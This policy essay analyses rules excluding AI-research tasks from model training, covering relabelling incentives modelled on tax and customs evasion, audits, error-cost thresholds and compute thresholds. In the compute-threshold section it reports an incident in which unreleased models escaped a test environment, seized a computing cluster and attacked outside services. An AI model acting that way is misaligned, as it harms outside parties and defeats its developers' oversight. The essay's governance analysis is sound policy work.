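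A task's price is probably less than its value to the developer. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing, so a developer that pays $2,000 for a task presumably expects more than $4,400 in return. The developer can also reuse the environment for later models.

Falsely labelling a single $2,000 task is hardly worthwhile, since even a 0.1% chance of a $2 million penalty cancels the gain. But developers buy tasks in bulk, through contracts that often run to six or seven figures a quarter. If one labelling decision covers a $2 million contract, the same penalty cancels the gain only if detection is certain. If the penalty were instead ten times the value of the relabelled training, a 10% chance of detection would cancel the gain for contracts of any size, but someone would have to estimate that value.

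These prices date from early 2026, and the market was growing fast. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Companies with budgets like these could treat a fixed $2 million penalty as a minor expense.

An auditor can more easily check the label on an environment that the developer bought, because the seller has its own description and an invoice. Sellers often supply the same environment to several developers, since exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. An auditor could then compare how each buyer labelled it. But developers are building more environments themselves, to avoid sellers' margins, to keep their training priorities confidential, and because they already have the expertise in some fields,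 including AI research. Machine learning environments are therefore among those most likely to have no outside record.

### Relabelling in tax and customs records

Nobody has measured how much relabelling an exclusion of machine learning tasks would cause. But tax and customs authorities have long dealt with the same incentive, and economists have found ways to estimate relabelling from the evidence it leaves.

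*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that taxed qualifying high-tech companies at 15% instead of 25%. From 2008, a large company had to spend at least 3% of its sales on R&D to qualify, a medium-sized one 4% and a small one 6%. Tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year show unusually many companies at or just above these thresholds. Companies clustered only at the threshold for their own size, which makes coincidence very unlikely.

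Some of these companies had really increased their research. To find those that had only changed the label, Chen and colleagues relied on the fact that Chinese accounting counts R&D as an administrative expense. A company that moves office costs into R&D will report lower costs in the rest of that category. Other administrative spending dropped suddenly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

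Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each company chooses how much to invest and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the records of large companies. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average. The share was 4.3% for companies at the tenth percentile and 42.3% at the ninetieth. Part of the drop in administrative costs could have had legitimate causes, such as more careful bookkeeping. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop had such causes, their other estimates barely changed.

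Companies in this study and AI developers under an exclusion could both gain from relabelling, though the companies wanted to get into a favoured category and a developer would want to stay out of a forbidden one. In the model, the relabelled share rose with the size of the tax cut. The cost of overstating R&D was low for small amounts and rose increasingly steeply, so the decision to relabel was easiest for companies already close to the threshold. Under an exclusion, the environments most at risk of relabelling are probably also those near the line, where a small change in the description is enough.

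Customs records allow a more direct comparison because the exporting and importing sides describe the same goods. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products in 1998. The gap between the two recorded values was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax. It was also larger when similar products carried a lower tax, as it would be if importers were declaring their goods as those products. The records are noisy because many goods only pass through Hong Kong, but Fisman and Wei found a similar pattern when they changed which products they included.

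China removed this incentive for furniture in 1997 by making tax rates uniform within narrow categories. In 1996, those rates had differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least. After the change, that 64% difference shrank to about 3%. An exclusion rule can't fully copy this remedy, because its purpose is to treat some tasks differently from others, but a drafter can still avoid treating near-identical tasks differently.

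A case involving Ford vans illustrates redesign. According to the US Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*, the government alleged that from 2009 to 2013 Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles at a duty of 2.5% instead of the 25% for cargo vans, and had the seats removed as soon as the vans cleared customs. On a $20,000 van, the difference in duty would be $4,500. Ford paid $365 million to settle but "strongly disagrees" with many of the government's descriptions and admits no liability, according to Reuters' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

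The settlement came about eleven years after the last of these imports. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) reports that an appeals court had ruled five years before the settlement that the vans were cargo vans. A company can still pay customs duty years late, but a developer that loses a similar case after eleven years will already have used the model, and probably several successors, in its research.

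Many wrong labels are not deliberate. The UK gives companies tax relief for R&D, so its tax authority, HMRC, must decide what counts as research. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, random audits raised HMRC's estimate of error and fraud for 2020–21 from 3.6% to 16.7% of the money claimed. About half the claims contained some mistake, but HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10%. The true share of deliberate cases may be higher, because caseworkers need evidence of intent before they classify a claim as fraud.

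HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes an illustrative case in which an adviser persuades a restaurant to claim tax relief for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000, pays the adviser £1,600, and later has to return the full £4,000 with interest. Under an exclusion rule, companies that sell environments could act like the adviser, since they would earn more by assuring customers that a doubtful task was permitted.

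### How breadth changes the incentive

A broader rule covers more ordinary work, which gives developers a reason to relabel more of their environments. Suppose a narrow rule covers 20 of a developer's environments and a broad rule covers 200. If relabelling an environment carries a 5% chance of detection and a $2 million penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the developer gains by relabelling any environment worth more than that to keep. If a quarter of the covered environments are worth that much, the developer has a reason to relabel 5 under the narrow rule and 50 under the broad one.

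The real difference could be larger, because a broad rule also removes many of the replacements, such as practice with decision trees. More staff would also make honest mistakes under a broad rule. For example, a team that simulates the climate on GPUs may not realise that the rule covers its work.

However, the broad rule depends mostly on which tools a task uses, and auditors can search for those automatically. If automatic searches raise the chance of detection from 5% to 15%, relabelling pays only for tasks worth more than $300,000. The middle rule may be harder to enforce than the other two, because it covers much valuable work and depends on what the agent does during the task.

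False labels also spoil the records that a regulator would use to judge the rule. Chen and colleagues found that relabelling made Chinese R&D look less productive than it was, because some of the reported spending had paid for no research. Suppose a developer files 50 machine learning environments under "systems programming", and the model is then good at AI research. The register shows no machine learning practice, so the regulator may wrongly conclude that skill at systems programming had transferred to AI research. It might then extend the rule to systems work or give up on exclusions altogether.

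Defenders of a broad rule can reply that a narrow one is easier to avoid. *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) argues that activities just either side of a tax line are usually close substitutes, so people switch between them. The US once used four features, such as central management and unlimited life, to decide whether a business was a partnership or a corporation, which paid more tax. Owners paid lawyers and accountants to rearrange these features without changing much about the business, and the government collected little extra tax. The Treasury then replaced the test with one based mainly on whether investors could trade shares in the business publicly, and public trading is much harder to give up.

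Weisbach (2000) uses a formal model to argue that the law should generally treat an item like its closest substitutes. The narrow rule treats close substitutes differently when it excludes cutting the training time of a small language model but permits speeding up the data loader that feeds the training. A developer can switch to the permitted task, record it accurately, and still give the model much of the same practice.

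So a narrow rule probably leads to more lawful avoidance, and a broad one to more false labels. The change in US corporate tax suggests that it also helps to base the rule on a feature that a developer can't change without losing most of what makes the task useful.

### Judging content instead of titles

The simplest remedy is to rely less on the developer's label. Since August 2023, HMRC, the UK tax authority, has required every claim for R&D tax relief to include details of the work; before that, about half of claimants sent none. A rule on training tasks could likewise require the developer to keep each environment's instructions, its grader and a few of the agent's attempts. A reviewer who hasn't seen the developer's label could then classify the environment and discuss any disagreement with the developer.

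The rule could also exclude a task if any accurate description of it falls under the exclusion. The developer would then gain nothing by labeling the hospital task "medicine" instead of "machine learning". But this would widen the rule, since a reviewer looking for a machine learning description could find one for many harmless tasks.

Redesigned tasks are harder to deal with because their new descriptions are true. Reviewers would have to examine what the agent practises, much as customs officials looked past the seats in Ford's vans. This review requires some of the judgement that a rule is supposed to avoid, so it makes sense to reserve it for environments that are expensive or near the rule's boundary.

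### Sampled audits

Auditors can't examine every environment closely, but a random sample can reveal widespread relabelling. Suppose 20 of a developer's 1,000 environments carry false labels and auditors examine 100 at random. If they recognise every false label they see, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half, the chance is still about 64%. If only one environment is relabelled, the chance of finding it is 10%, or 5% if auditors are as likely to miss a false label as to recognise it. An audit of this size would therefore do more to prevent large-scale relabelling than isolated cases, especially if one false label led to a full inspection.

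Random samples also show how common the problem is. Audits of suspicious cases catch more errors for the same effort, but they can't show how many errors are in the cases that looked fine. HMRC's estimate for 2020–21 more than quadrupled once it checked claims at random, so a regulator that investigated only complaints could wrongly think a rule was working well.

HMRC has since increased its R&D compliance staff from around 100 to over 500 and checked 17% of claims in 2023–24. Its estimate of error and fraud has fallen from 17.6% of the money claimed in 2021–22 to 5.3% in its accounts for 2025–26. The audits probably caused part of this fall, but HMRC also changed the rules for claiming, and the number of claims fell by about a fifth in one year. Some genuine claimants may have stopped applying, a concern the UK's Chartered Institute of Taxation raises in *R&D tax relief crackdown deterring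 genuine claims, Institute warns*. Developers under a strict audit might similarly drop useful environments that the rule permits.

Audits of AI training would have to be faster than HMRC's checks, which took 246 days on average in 2023–24, long enough for a developer to train and release a new model. But a regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, and Chen and colleagues found that monitoring fewer firms more closely makes relabelling more costly for each one.

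### Advance rulings

A developer that is honestly unsure could ask the regulator before training. HMRC is testing a service like this for R&D relief. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* lists the questions a small or medium-sized company may ask, including whether a project counts as R&D. The pilot opened in May, and HMRC aims to answer complete applications within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026).

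Companies may not use it much. The tax website Ross Martin notes that HMRC's older service has not been popular, although only first-time claimants can use that one. Givati's *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) found that US taxpayers rarely ask for advance rulings and argued that the strategic disadvantages of asking usually outweigh the advantages. An AI developer might worry that asking about an environment would draw attention to it when no auditor would otherwise have examined it. The developer would also have to describe training plans it prefers to keep secret.

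Rulings take up the authority's time as well. In *Do investors request advance tax rulings to alleviate tax risk*, Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2014) used a model to show that tax authorities usually gain from offering rulings only if doing so makes audits much cheaper or detection more likely. Otherwise, an authority may need to limit rulings to certain classes of investment or vary the fee. A regulator of AI training could likewise limit rulings to types of task that come up often, such as data loaders, and publish each ruling without naming the developer, so that other companies could rely on it without asking. If developers are reluctant to request rulings, the regulator could make them compulsory for the most expensive environments near the rule's boundary.

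### Protecting people who report relabelling

An auditor can see that a label is wrong but often can't tell why somebody chose it. The engineers who wrote the label or the contractors who built the environment may know. Laws that protect them from dismissal or lawsuits for reporting to the regulator would raise the chance of detection without more audits. If audits have a 5% chance of catching a relabelled environment and staff independently have a 6% chance of reporting it, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.94, or 10.7%, which is just enough to deter relabelling in the $200,000 example.

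Staff messages about the change could also show whether it was deliberate, which is the hardest part for an auditor to prove. But staff who own shares in the company may not want to report it, and an engineer who sees only one environment may not realise that its label is false. A confidential channel for asking the regulator how the rule applies would help people who are unsure, as long as the law also protects those who raise a concern in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

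## Choosing the boundary when the two errors cost different amounts

Even a rule that nobody evades will exclude some harmless tasks and permit some risky ones. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists avoiding both errors as one of its requirements for a legal definition. None of the three candidate rules avoids both, so the rule-maker has to decide how many harmless tasks to give up for each risky one excluded.

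### One uncertain task

The simplest case is a single task that either matters for AI research ability or doesn't, when nobody is sure which. Fixing a bug in a machine learning library might be one. Let p be the probability that the task matters, C_over the cost of excluding it if it doesn't, and C_under the cost of permitting it if it does. Excluding the task has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and permitting it has an expected cost of p × C_under. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when

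p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed risk is nine times as bad as a needless exclusion, the threshold is 10%, so the rule-maker should exclude a task with an 11% chance of mattering even though it is probably harmless. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and to 75% if a needless exclusion is three times as bad as a missed risk.

Courts face the same choice when they set a standard of proof. Deciding for whichever side is more likely to be right sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense if mistakes in either direction are equally harmful. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, works out the best standard for monopoly cases from the harm that errors cause and concludes that it should be higher than 50%.

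The essay defends part of Easterbrook's argument in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Easterbrook wanted courts to minimise the sum of three costs: harmful business practices that courts allow, useful practices that they forbid or discourage, and running the legal system itself. His example is "tying", in which a seller refuses to sell one product without another. He supposes that 5% of tying arrangements do harm. If courts judge 10% of cases wrongly, they condemn about twice as many useful arrangements as harmful ones.

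The same arithmetic applies to training tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks matter for AI research and reviewers misjudge one task in ten. They will exclude 45 tasks that matter and 95 that don't. These counts alone don't settle whether the exclusions are worthwhile, though Easterbrook took such numbers as a reason to presume that a practice is lawful. If a needless exclusion counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed risk as 9, the reviewers give up 95 units of useful practice and avoid 405 units of harm. If the two errors are equally bad, they give up 95 units to avoid 45. The loss and the benefit are equal when a missed risk is about 2.1 times as bad as a needless exclusion.

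Easterbrook thought that in competition law, needless bans did more harm than wrongly allowing a practice. He reasoned that when a court wrongly allows a monopolist's practice, high prices eventually attract competitors, who undo the damage, but when it wrongly forbids a useful one, every other company has to avoid it too, and the benefits may never return. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, replied that Easterbrook's school overstates how often courts condemn useful practices and how much that matters, and understates the harm from the practices they allow. Baker accepts error cost analysis as a neutral method and blames the assumptions that people put into it.

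Easterbrook's main assumption fits AI training poorly. If a model is allowed to become good at AI research, market forces don't correct the mistake. The model helps build a successor that is even better at it, and competition gives other developers a reason to copy the training. By contrast, a developer can restore a wrongly excluded task in its next model if the regulator is willing to change the rule. Some of Easterbrook's argument still applies, however. Easterbrook observed that companies stop defending a practice once it is illegal, so courts never hear the evidence in its favour. A developer that had excluded a kind of task from training for years would likewise have little evidence of what it was missing.

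### Why the threshold fails for a whole rule

The formula treats a task as either risky or harmless, but many tasks are both useful and risky. Training a network to forecast hurricanes helps meteorologists and also gives an agent practice at managing training runs. If everyone agreed that this practice added something to AI research ability, p would be 1 and the formula would exclude the task, no matter how small the addition or how valuable the forecasts. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* notes that lawyers who weigh a rule's benefits and burdens differently can disagree about what is over-inclusive. They could therefore disagree about whether to exclude the hurricane task even if they agreed on all the facts.

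Judging tasks one at a time also ignores substitutes. Suppose either of two tasks is enough to teach an agent to find out why a training run has stalled. The skill would do 9 units of harm, and each task has 1 unit of value in other uses. Removing only one task gives up 1 unit of value and prevents no harm, because the agent still learns the skill from the other, while removing both gives up 2 units of value and prevents 9 units of harm. A reviewer who considered each removal by itself would keep both tasks, even though removing both is better.

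A reviewer can just as easily make the opposite mistake by looking only at what each task teaches and excluding both. That would be right if no other task taught the skill, but if the rule permits a third task that teaches it, the exclusion loses 2 units and prevents no harm.

It makes more sense to group tasks by the skill they teach and decide on each group as a whole. The middle rule, for example, excludes speeding up GPU code for neural networks but permits the same work for weather simulations. The rule-maker should compare excluding both kinds of task with excluding neither. Excluding only the neural network tasks could deprive the agent of the practice most specific to neural networks without making it much worse at AI research. Weisbach's advice on tax law, to treat an item like its closest substitutes, leads to the same conclusion.

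### Transfer lowers the benefit and the cost

Most groups of tasks have partial substitutes outside the group. If a share t of the lost skill returns through transfer from other training, then

loss = (1 − t) × direct gain

The direct gain is what practice on the excluded tasks would add if no other training taught the same skill. In the bug-fixing experiment by Xie and colleagues, neighbouring tasks achieved 77% of the direct gain. If t were also 77%, the exclusion would remove only 23% of it.

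The formula applies separately to AI research ability and to useful abilities such as data science. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the direct gains from a group of tasks would add 10 units of harm from AI research ability and 5 units of value in other fields.

| Share of AI research ability that returns | Share of useful ability that returns | Harm prevented | Value forfeited | Net benefit of exclusion |
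|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When both shares are 80%, the harm that exclusion prevents is twice the value it sacrifices, the same ratio as with no transfer. High transfer alone is therefore not a reason to reject the rule. But it shrinks the net benefit from 5 units to 1, so the rule is no longer worth having if reviewing the tasks and auditing the developer uses up 2 units.

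When the shares differ, the comparison can go either way. A group of tasks is a good candidate for exclusion if other training can supply the useful part of what it teaches but not the risky part. Tasks about keeping very large pretraining runs stable may fit, because few people outside AI companies need that skill and an agent is unlikely to pick it up elsewhere. Contests with medical scans look like a poor candidate, because ordinary coding can supply much of what they teach about running experiments but little of what they teach about leakage. Nobody has measured the two shares for either group, so this is a judgement about which experiments to run first as much as about where to draw the line.

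### A worked comparison of the three rules

To compare whole rules, a rule-maker can add up the harm that remains and the value that the rule forfeits:

total cost = H × residual ability + forfeited value

H is the expected harm from the full gain in AI research ability, minus the benefits of faster AI research. One unit is the usefulness lost under the narrow rule, so an H of 20 means that the expected net harm from the full gain is 20 times as large as that loss. If H is zero or negative, no exclusion is worthwhile.

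The inputs below are all illustrative. The narrow rule would leave a residual ability of 0.85 if, for example, the excluded tasks supplied half of the gain and other training restored 70% of the loss (1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85). That figure is also close to the 83% from Moonshot's exploit test, though that test measured a different ability. The last row covers the case where developers relabel many of their tasks under the broad rule, which brings back some of the useful practice and some of the risk.

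| Rule | Residual ability | Forfeited value | Total cost if H = 5 | H = 20 | H = 30 | H = 40 | H = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Narrow | 0.85 | 1 | 5.25 | 18 | 26.5 | 35 | 52 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 6 | 9.5 | 20 | 27 | 34 | 48 |
| Broad | 0.30 | 15 | 16.5 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 33 |
| Broad, with relabelling | 0.60 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 29 | 35 | 47 |

Without relabelling, the narrow rule is better than no rule when 0.15 × H exceeds 1, or when H is above about 6.7. The broad rule is better than the narrow one when 0.55 × H exceeds 14, or when H is above about 25.5.

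The middle rule never gives the smallest total loss. Moving from the narrow rule to the middle one forfeits 5 more units and lowers residual ability by 0.15, or about 33 units forfeited per unit of ability removed. Moving from the middle rule to the broad one forfeits another 9 units and lowers residual ability by 0.40, or 22.5 per unit. Anyone who thinks the harm is large enough to justify the first move should therefore accept the second as well. Real rules could easily follow this pattern, because the middle rule leaves many neighbouring tasks in training, and much of the ability may disappear only when those are excluded too.

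Modest changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If the middle rule's residual ability were 0.60, it would be the best rule for H between 20 and 30. The broad rule's residual ability of 0.30 matters even more and has the least evidence to support it. If it were 0.60, with the forfeited value still at 15, the narrow rule would be best up to an H of about 33, the middle rule between about 33 and 90, and the broad rule only above 90.

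Relabelling also helps the middle rule in this comparison. With the figures in the last row, the narrow rule is best up to an H of about 33, the middle rule from there to 50, and the broad rule above 50. But developers would relabel tasks under the middle rule too. If that changed its figures to 0.75 and 5, the middle rule would lose its advantage. All three rules would cost the same at an H of 40, with the narrow rule best below that and the broad rule best above it.

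The Harvard Law Review note *rule porousness* (2008) argues that an over-inclusive rule that people often break can sometimes replace a complicated rule that everyone follows. This works if people mostly break the rule where it serves no purpose. In the table, relabelling saves 4 units of useful practice and restores 0.30 of the ability, so it does more harm than good whenever H is above about 13. Developers would also choose which tasks to relabel based on their own interests, and they may most want to keep the ones that speed up their own research.

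### How much detail the rule should have

These totals leave out the work of writing and applying the rule, which depends on the wording. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire. One rule stops them flying at 60. Another stops anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. Everybody understands the age limit, but it grounds some safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air. The unreasonable-risk test is closer to the rule's purpose, but officials will disagree about what it means. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply.

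An exclusion rule can take similar forms. The broad rule's ban on tasks that use accelerators is like the age limit. A ban on any task that "substantially improves AI research ability" is like the test of unreasonable risk, and a scoring table for each task's tools, grader and deliverable is like the medical tables. As Diver notes, making a vague rule more exact may only replace mistakes in applying it with mistakes in writing it. A reviewer might misjudge whether a data loader "substantially" improves AI research ability, and a drafter who lists the forbidden components might forget to include data loaders.

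Diver favours flexible or intricate rules when misclassification has serious consequences, and simple rules when people can easily hide what they do or officials have to decide a great many cases. All three conditions hold for AI training, so his advice supports both kinds of rule.

When a restriction's content is decided matters, as well as how detailed it is. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content is settled afterwards. A rule might list the substances a factory may not release into a river, while a standard might ban releasing "hazardous" ones and leave a court to decide later which those are. A standard is risky for AI training because the model would already have learned the skill by the time anyone decided whether the task was excluded. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compares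 the two approaches for advanced AI, adds that compliance with a rule is usually easier to verify, though companies may follow a rule's wording without regard for its purpose and look for loopholes.

A rule can still be detailed. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) argues that precision is most worthwhile when the acts in one category differ widely in how much harm they do and when people can learn the details easily. Machine learning tasks differ widely in harm, and the few companies that train leading models have the resources to study a long rule. Similarly, most drivers ignore the rules on moving dangerous chemicals, but the few who carry such chemicals have good reason to learn them. Kaplow also argues that high spending on compliance does not prove that a law is too complicated, because companies may spend the money to find out which of their activities are harmful.

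Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, turn the trade-off into a formula. A lawmaker chooses the level of detail that maximises

N × V − F − N × C

Adding detail to a law makes it more valuable each time people apply it and lowers the cost of deciding each case, but it also raises the cost of writing the law. A clause that separates neural-network kernels from other GPU code might cost $50,000 to draft and agree, and bring a benefit of $100 per decision. It would pay for itself after 500 tasks, which a large developer could reach quickly. But if new training software made the clause obsolete after 300 tasks, the drafter would lose $20,000.

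The warning about obsolescence goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). As Fon and Parisi describe it, the paper argued that total cost should decide how detailed a law is, that rules work best where people behave in similar ways, and that detailed laws go out of date faster. An exclusion rule would apply to many tasks in a field that changes quickly. Frequent use favours a more detailed rule, but rapid change favours a simpler one, and Fon and Parisi's model has no general result for cases where both increase together. One sensible response is to be detailed about the parts of the field that change slowly. What a grader scores, such as a language model's error on unseen text, is likely to stay recognisable for longer than the name of a software library.

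Diver also suggests testing a draft before adopting it. The rule-maker gives invented cases to a sample of the people who would use the rule. How often their answers match the rule-maker's shows how well the wording fits its purpose, how often they agree with each other shows how clear it is, and how long they take shows how hard it is to apply. Diver considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but a regulator could run such a test on AI training tasks with a few dozen engineers.

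The regulator would need to weight each mistake by the harm it causes. Suppose engineers classify 100 tasks under two drafts of the rule. With the first draft they get 90 right and wrongly permit ten risky tasks, and with the second they get 80 right and wrongly exclude twenty harmless ones. If permitting a risky task causes 9 units of harm and excluding a harmless one causes 1, the first draft leads to 90 units of harm and the second to 20, even though the first is more accurate.

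### Precaution and its limits

The case for a broad rule depends on how bad the missed harm could be. If a model's AI research ability could set off a feedback loop that people can't control, a regulator who waits for a good ablation may get the result too late to use it. A hospital with a worse data-science assistant suffers a real loss but can recover. Raising C_under to 999 while keeping C_over at 1 lowers the threshold for a single task to 0.1%, which almost any machine learning task would exceed. In the comparison of rules, setting H to 1,000 gives a total cost of 1,000 without a rule, 851 with the narrow rule, 706 with the middle one and 315 with the broad one.

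Even an unlikely catastrophe can make the broad rule better. Suppose H has a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 200. The average is 24.5, and the narrow rule is slightly better. If the chance of 200 is 11%, the average is about 26.5 and the broad rule is better. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within one percentage point. People who favour precaution conclude that the regulator should lean towards a broad rule, because being wrong about the 200 would do much more harm than being wrong about the 5.

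A large H is a reason to lower the risk, but a broad rule may not lower it much. If transfer, notes and relabelling left a residual ability of 0.95 under the broad rule, H would have to be above 300 for that rule to be better than no rule. An argument based only on the size of the harm also sets no limit on how much to ban. With a large enough H, under the formula, a ban on all coding practice is better than the broad rule, and a ban on training advanced models is better than either. Someone who believes that H is that large has a good case for stopping such training, but a rule about machine learning tasks would be a weak substitute.

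The worked comparison also assumes that harm falls in proportion to ability, which may not be true of a feedback loop. The loop might sustain itself only if a model keeps more than half of the full gain. In that case, the narrow and middle rules would prevent no harm. The broad rule would prevent all of it, at a loss of 15 units, if the model's residual ability were 0.30, but none of it if relabelling raised that figure to 0.60. Such a threshold makes a broad rule more attractive only if the regulator is confident of enforcing it.

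The broad rule also weakens safety research, so the benefits lost can include protection. If that made the remaining ability 50% more harmful, an H of 100 would in effect become 150 under the broad rule. The total loss would be 0.30 × 150 + 15 = 60, still well below the 100 units lost with no rule. With relabelling it would be 0.60 × 150 + 11 = 101, slightly worse than having no rule. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns more generally that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public.

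The same paper warns that AI companies can move fairly easily, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete for their business. A company that stays and complies may also lose customers to rivals that don't, which may speed up the rivals' research. If rivals' progress cancels half of every reduction in risk while the forfeited value stays the same, the harm needed to justify each rule doubles. The narrow rule then becomes worthwhile at an H of about 13, and the broad rule becomes better than the narrow one at about 51. This calculation may overstate the problem, because customers who can switch to a rival's agent also lose less from the exclusion.

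Developers that obey a rule can also lose ground to domestic rivals that are subject to it but evade it. *Truthful AI* (2021), on standards for honest AI systems, points out that a standard that is expensive to follow and cheap to evade punishes honest companies the most. It recommends keeping the expected penalty above the cost of complying. In the worked comparison, the broad rule loses 15 times as much usefulness as the narrow one. If developers' compliance costs rise in the same proportion, the expected penalty also has to be 15 times as large, or developers that obey the broad rule will fall behind those that only claim to.

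## What to add to a task rule, or use instead of it

A narrow task rule does nothing about AI research ability that a model gains from permitted training, and a broad rule limits that ability only by excluding a lot of useful training. Other rules could apply to the finished model's abilities, the computing power used to build it, or what the company does with it. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed rules of each kind. They vary in how much AI research ability they cover, how much harmless work they restrict, and how easily an outsider can check compliance. Nearly all of them also require someone to define AI research.

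### Licensing a training run or outlawing its result

Forethought proposes limiting training runs only if they exceed a set amount of computing power and aim to produce AI with certain dangerous abilities, such as automating machine learning research, machine learning engineering or chip design. In one version, companies would need a licence for any run above the computing limit. To get it, they would have to earn the regulator's trust, accept oversight and agree not to try to improve the automation of AI R&D. In the other version, they would need no licence, but it would be illegal to produce a large system that meaningfully improved that automation. Forethought considers licensing more restrictive and the ban riskier.

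Only the outcome ban deals fully with transfer. A developer can keep a promise not to train a model for AI research and still end up with one that is good at it, much as Moonshot collected hacking tasks without setting out to. An outcome ban covers the ability wherever it came from, including relabelled tasks and ordinary coding. But it can have some of the drawbacks of a broad task rule. If data science and AI research depend on largely the same skills, a developer may have to make a model worse at data science too in order to comply.

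The comparison with fraud only partly answers the objection that nobody can draw a bright line. People who commit fraud know they are lying, whereas a developer may not know before training how good a model will be at AI research. Courts have also had centuries to work out what counts as fraud, but none has said how much improvement is "meaningful". Even fraud law can be too vague. In Skilling v. United States (2010), the Supreme Court limited a law against depriving people of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks because a wider reading would have raised constitutional problems.

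In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that whether laws restricting dangerous AI survive in US courts will depend on how specific they are. They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, and that courts would probably allow licensing either way. A training exclusion controls what may change the weights, so it may be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. But courts have not settled how far software counts as speech. In a 1996 case about encryption software, a district court sided with a programmer who argued that export licensing restricted his speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

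A licence handles vagueness better than an outcome ban does, because a company that is unsure can get an answer before it pays for the training. But Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law and that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. They also advise regulators to state exactly what a company is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Under an outcome ban, a developer could reduce its legal risk by testing the model during training and stopping if it came close to the limit. Forethought suggests regular audits of this kind, with supervisors working inside the company. Penalties could include prison or a ban on training further models.

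### Compute thresholds as a filter

A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition. The threshold is relatively easy to check, and a developer can't get below it by describing its tasks differently. But it doesn't determine which tasks to exclude, since the same amount of compute can go into tasks of any kind.

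The right compute threshold is hard to choose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. A threshold of 10²⁶ would still exempt most of this year's models from a leading company, including some that advanced the frontier.

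Anthropic's Sam McCandlish draws the same conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, saying that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

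Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants a review of the criteria at least once a year and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability.

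David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is too low. In October, he wrote that a draft bill using this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said it was about 100 times below the compute used for leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports as roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakens this objection, because most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold. Revenue and spending tests would also exempt most startups.

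Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations now would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after, so it would soon fall below Anthropic's threshold too. As backslashN points out, this is also a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models could be trained on clusters too small to monitor.

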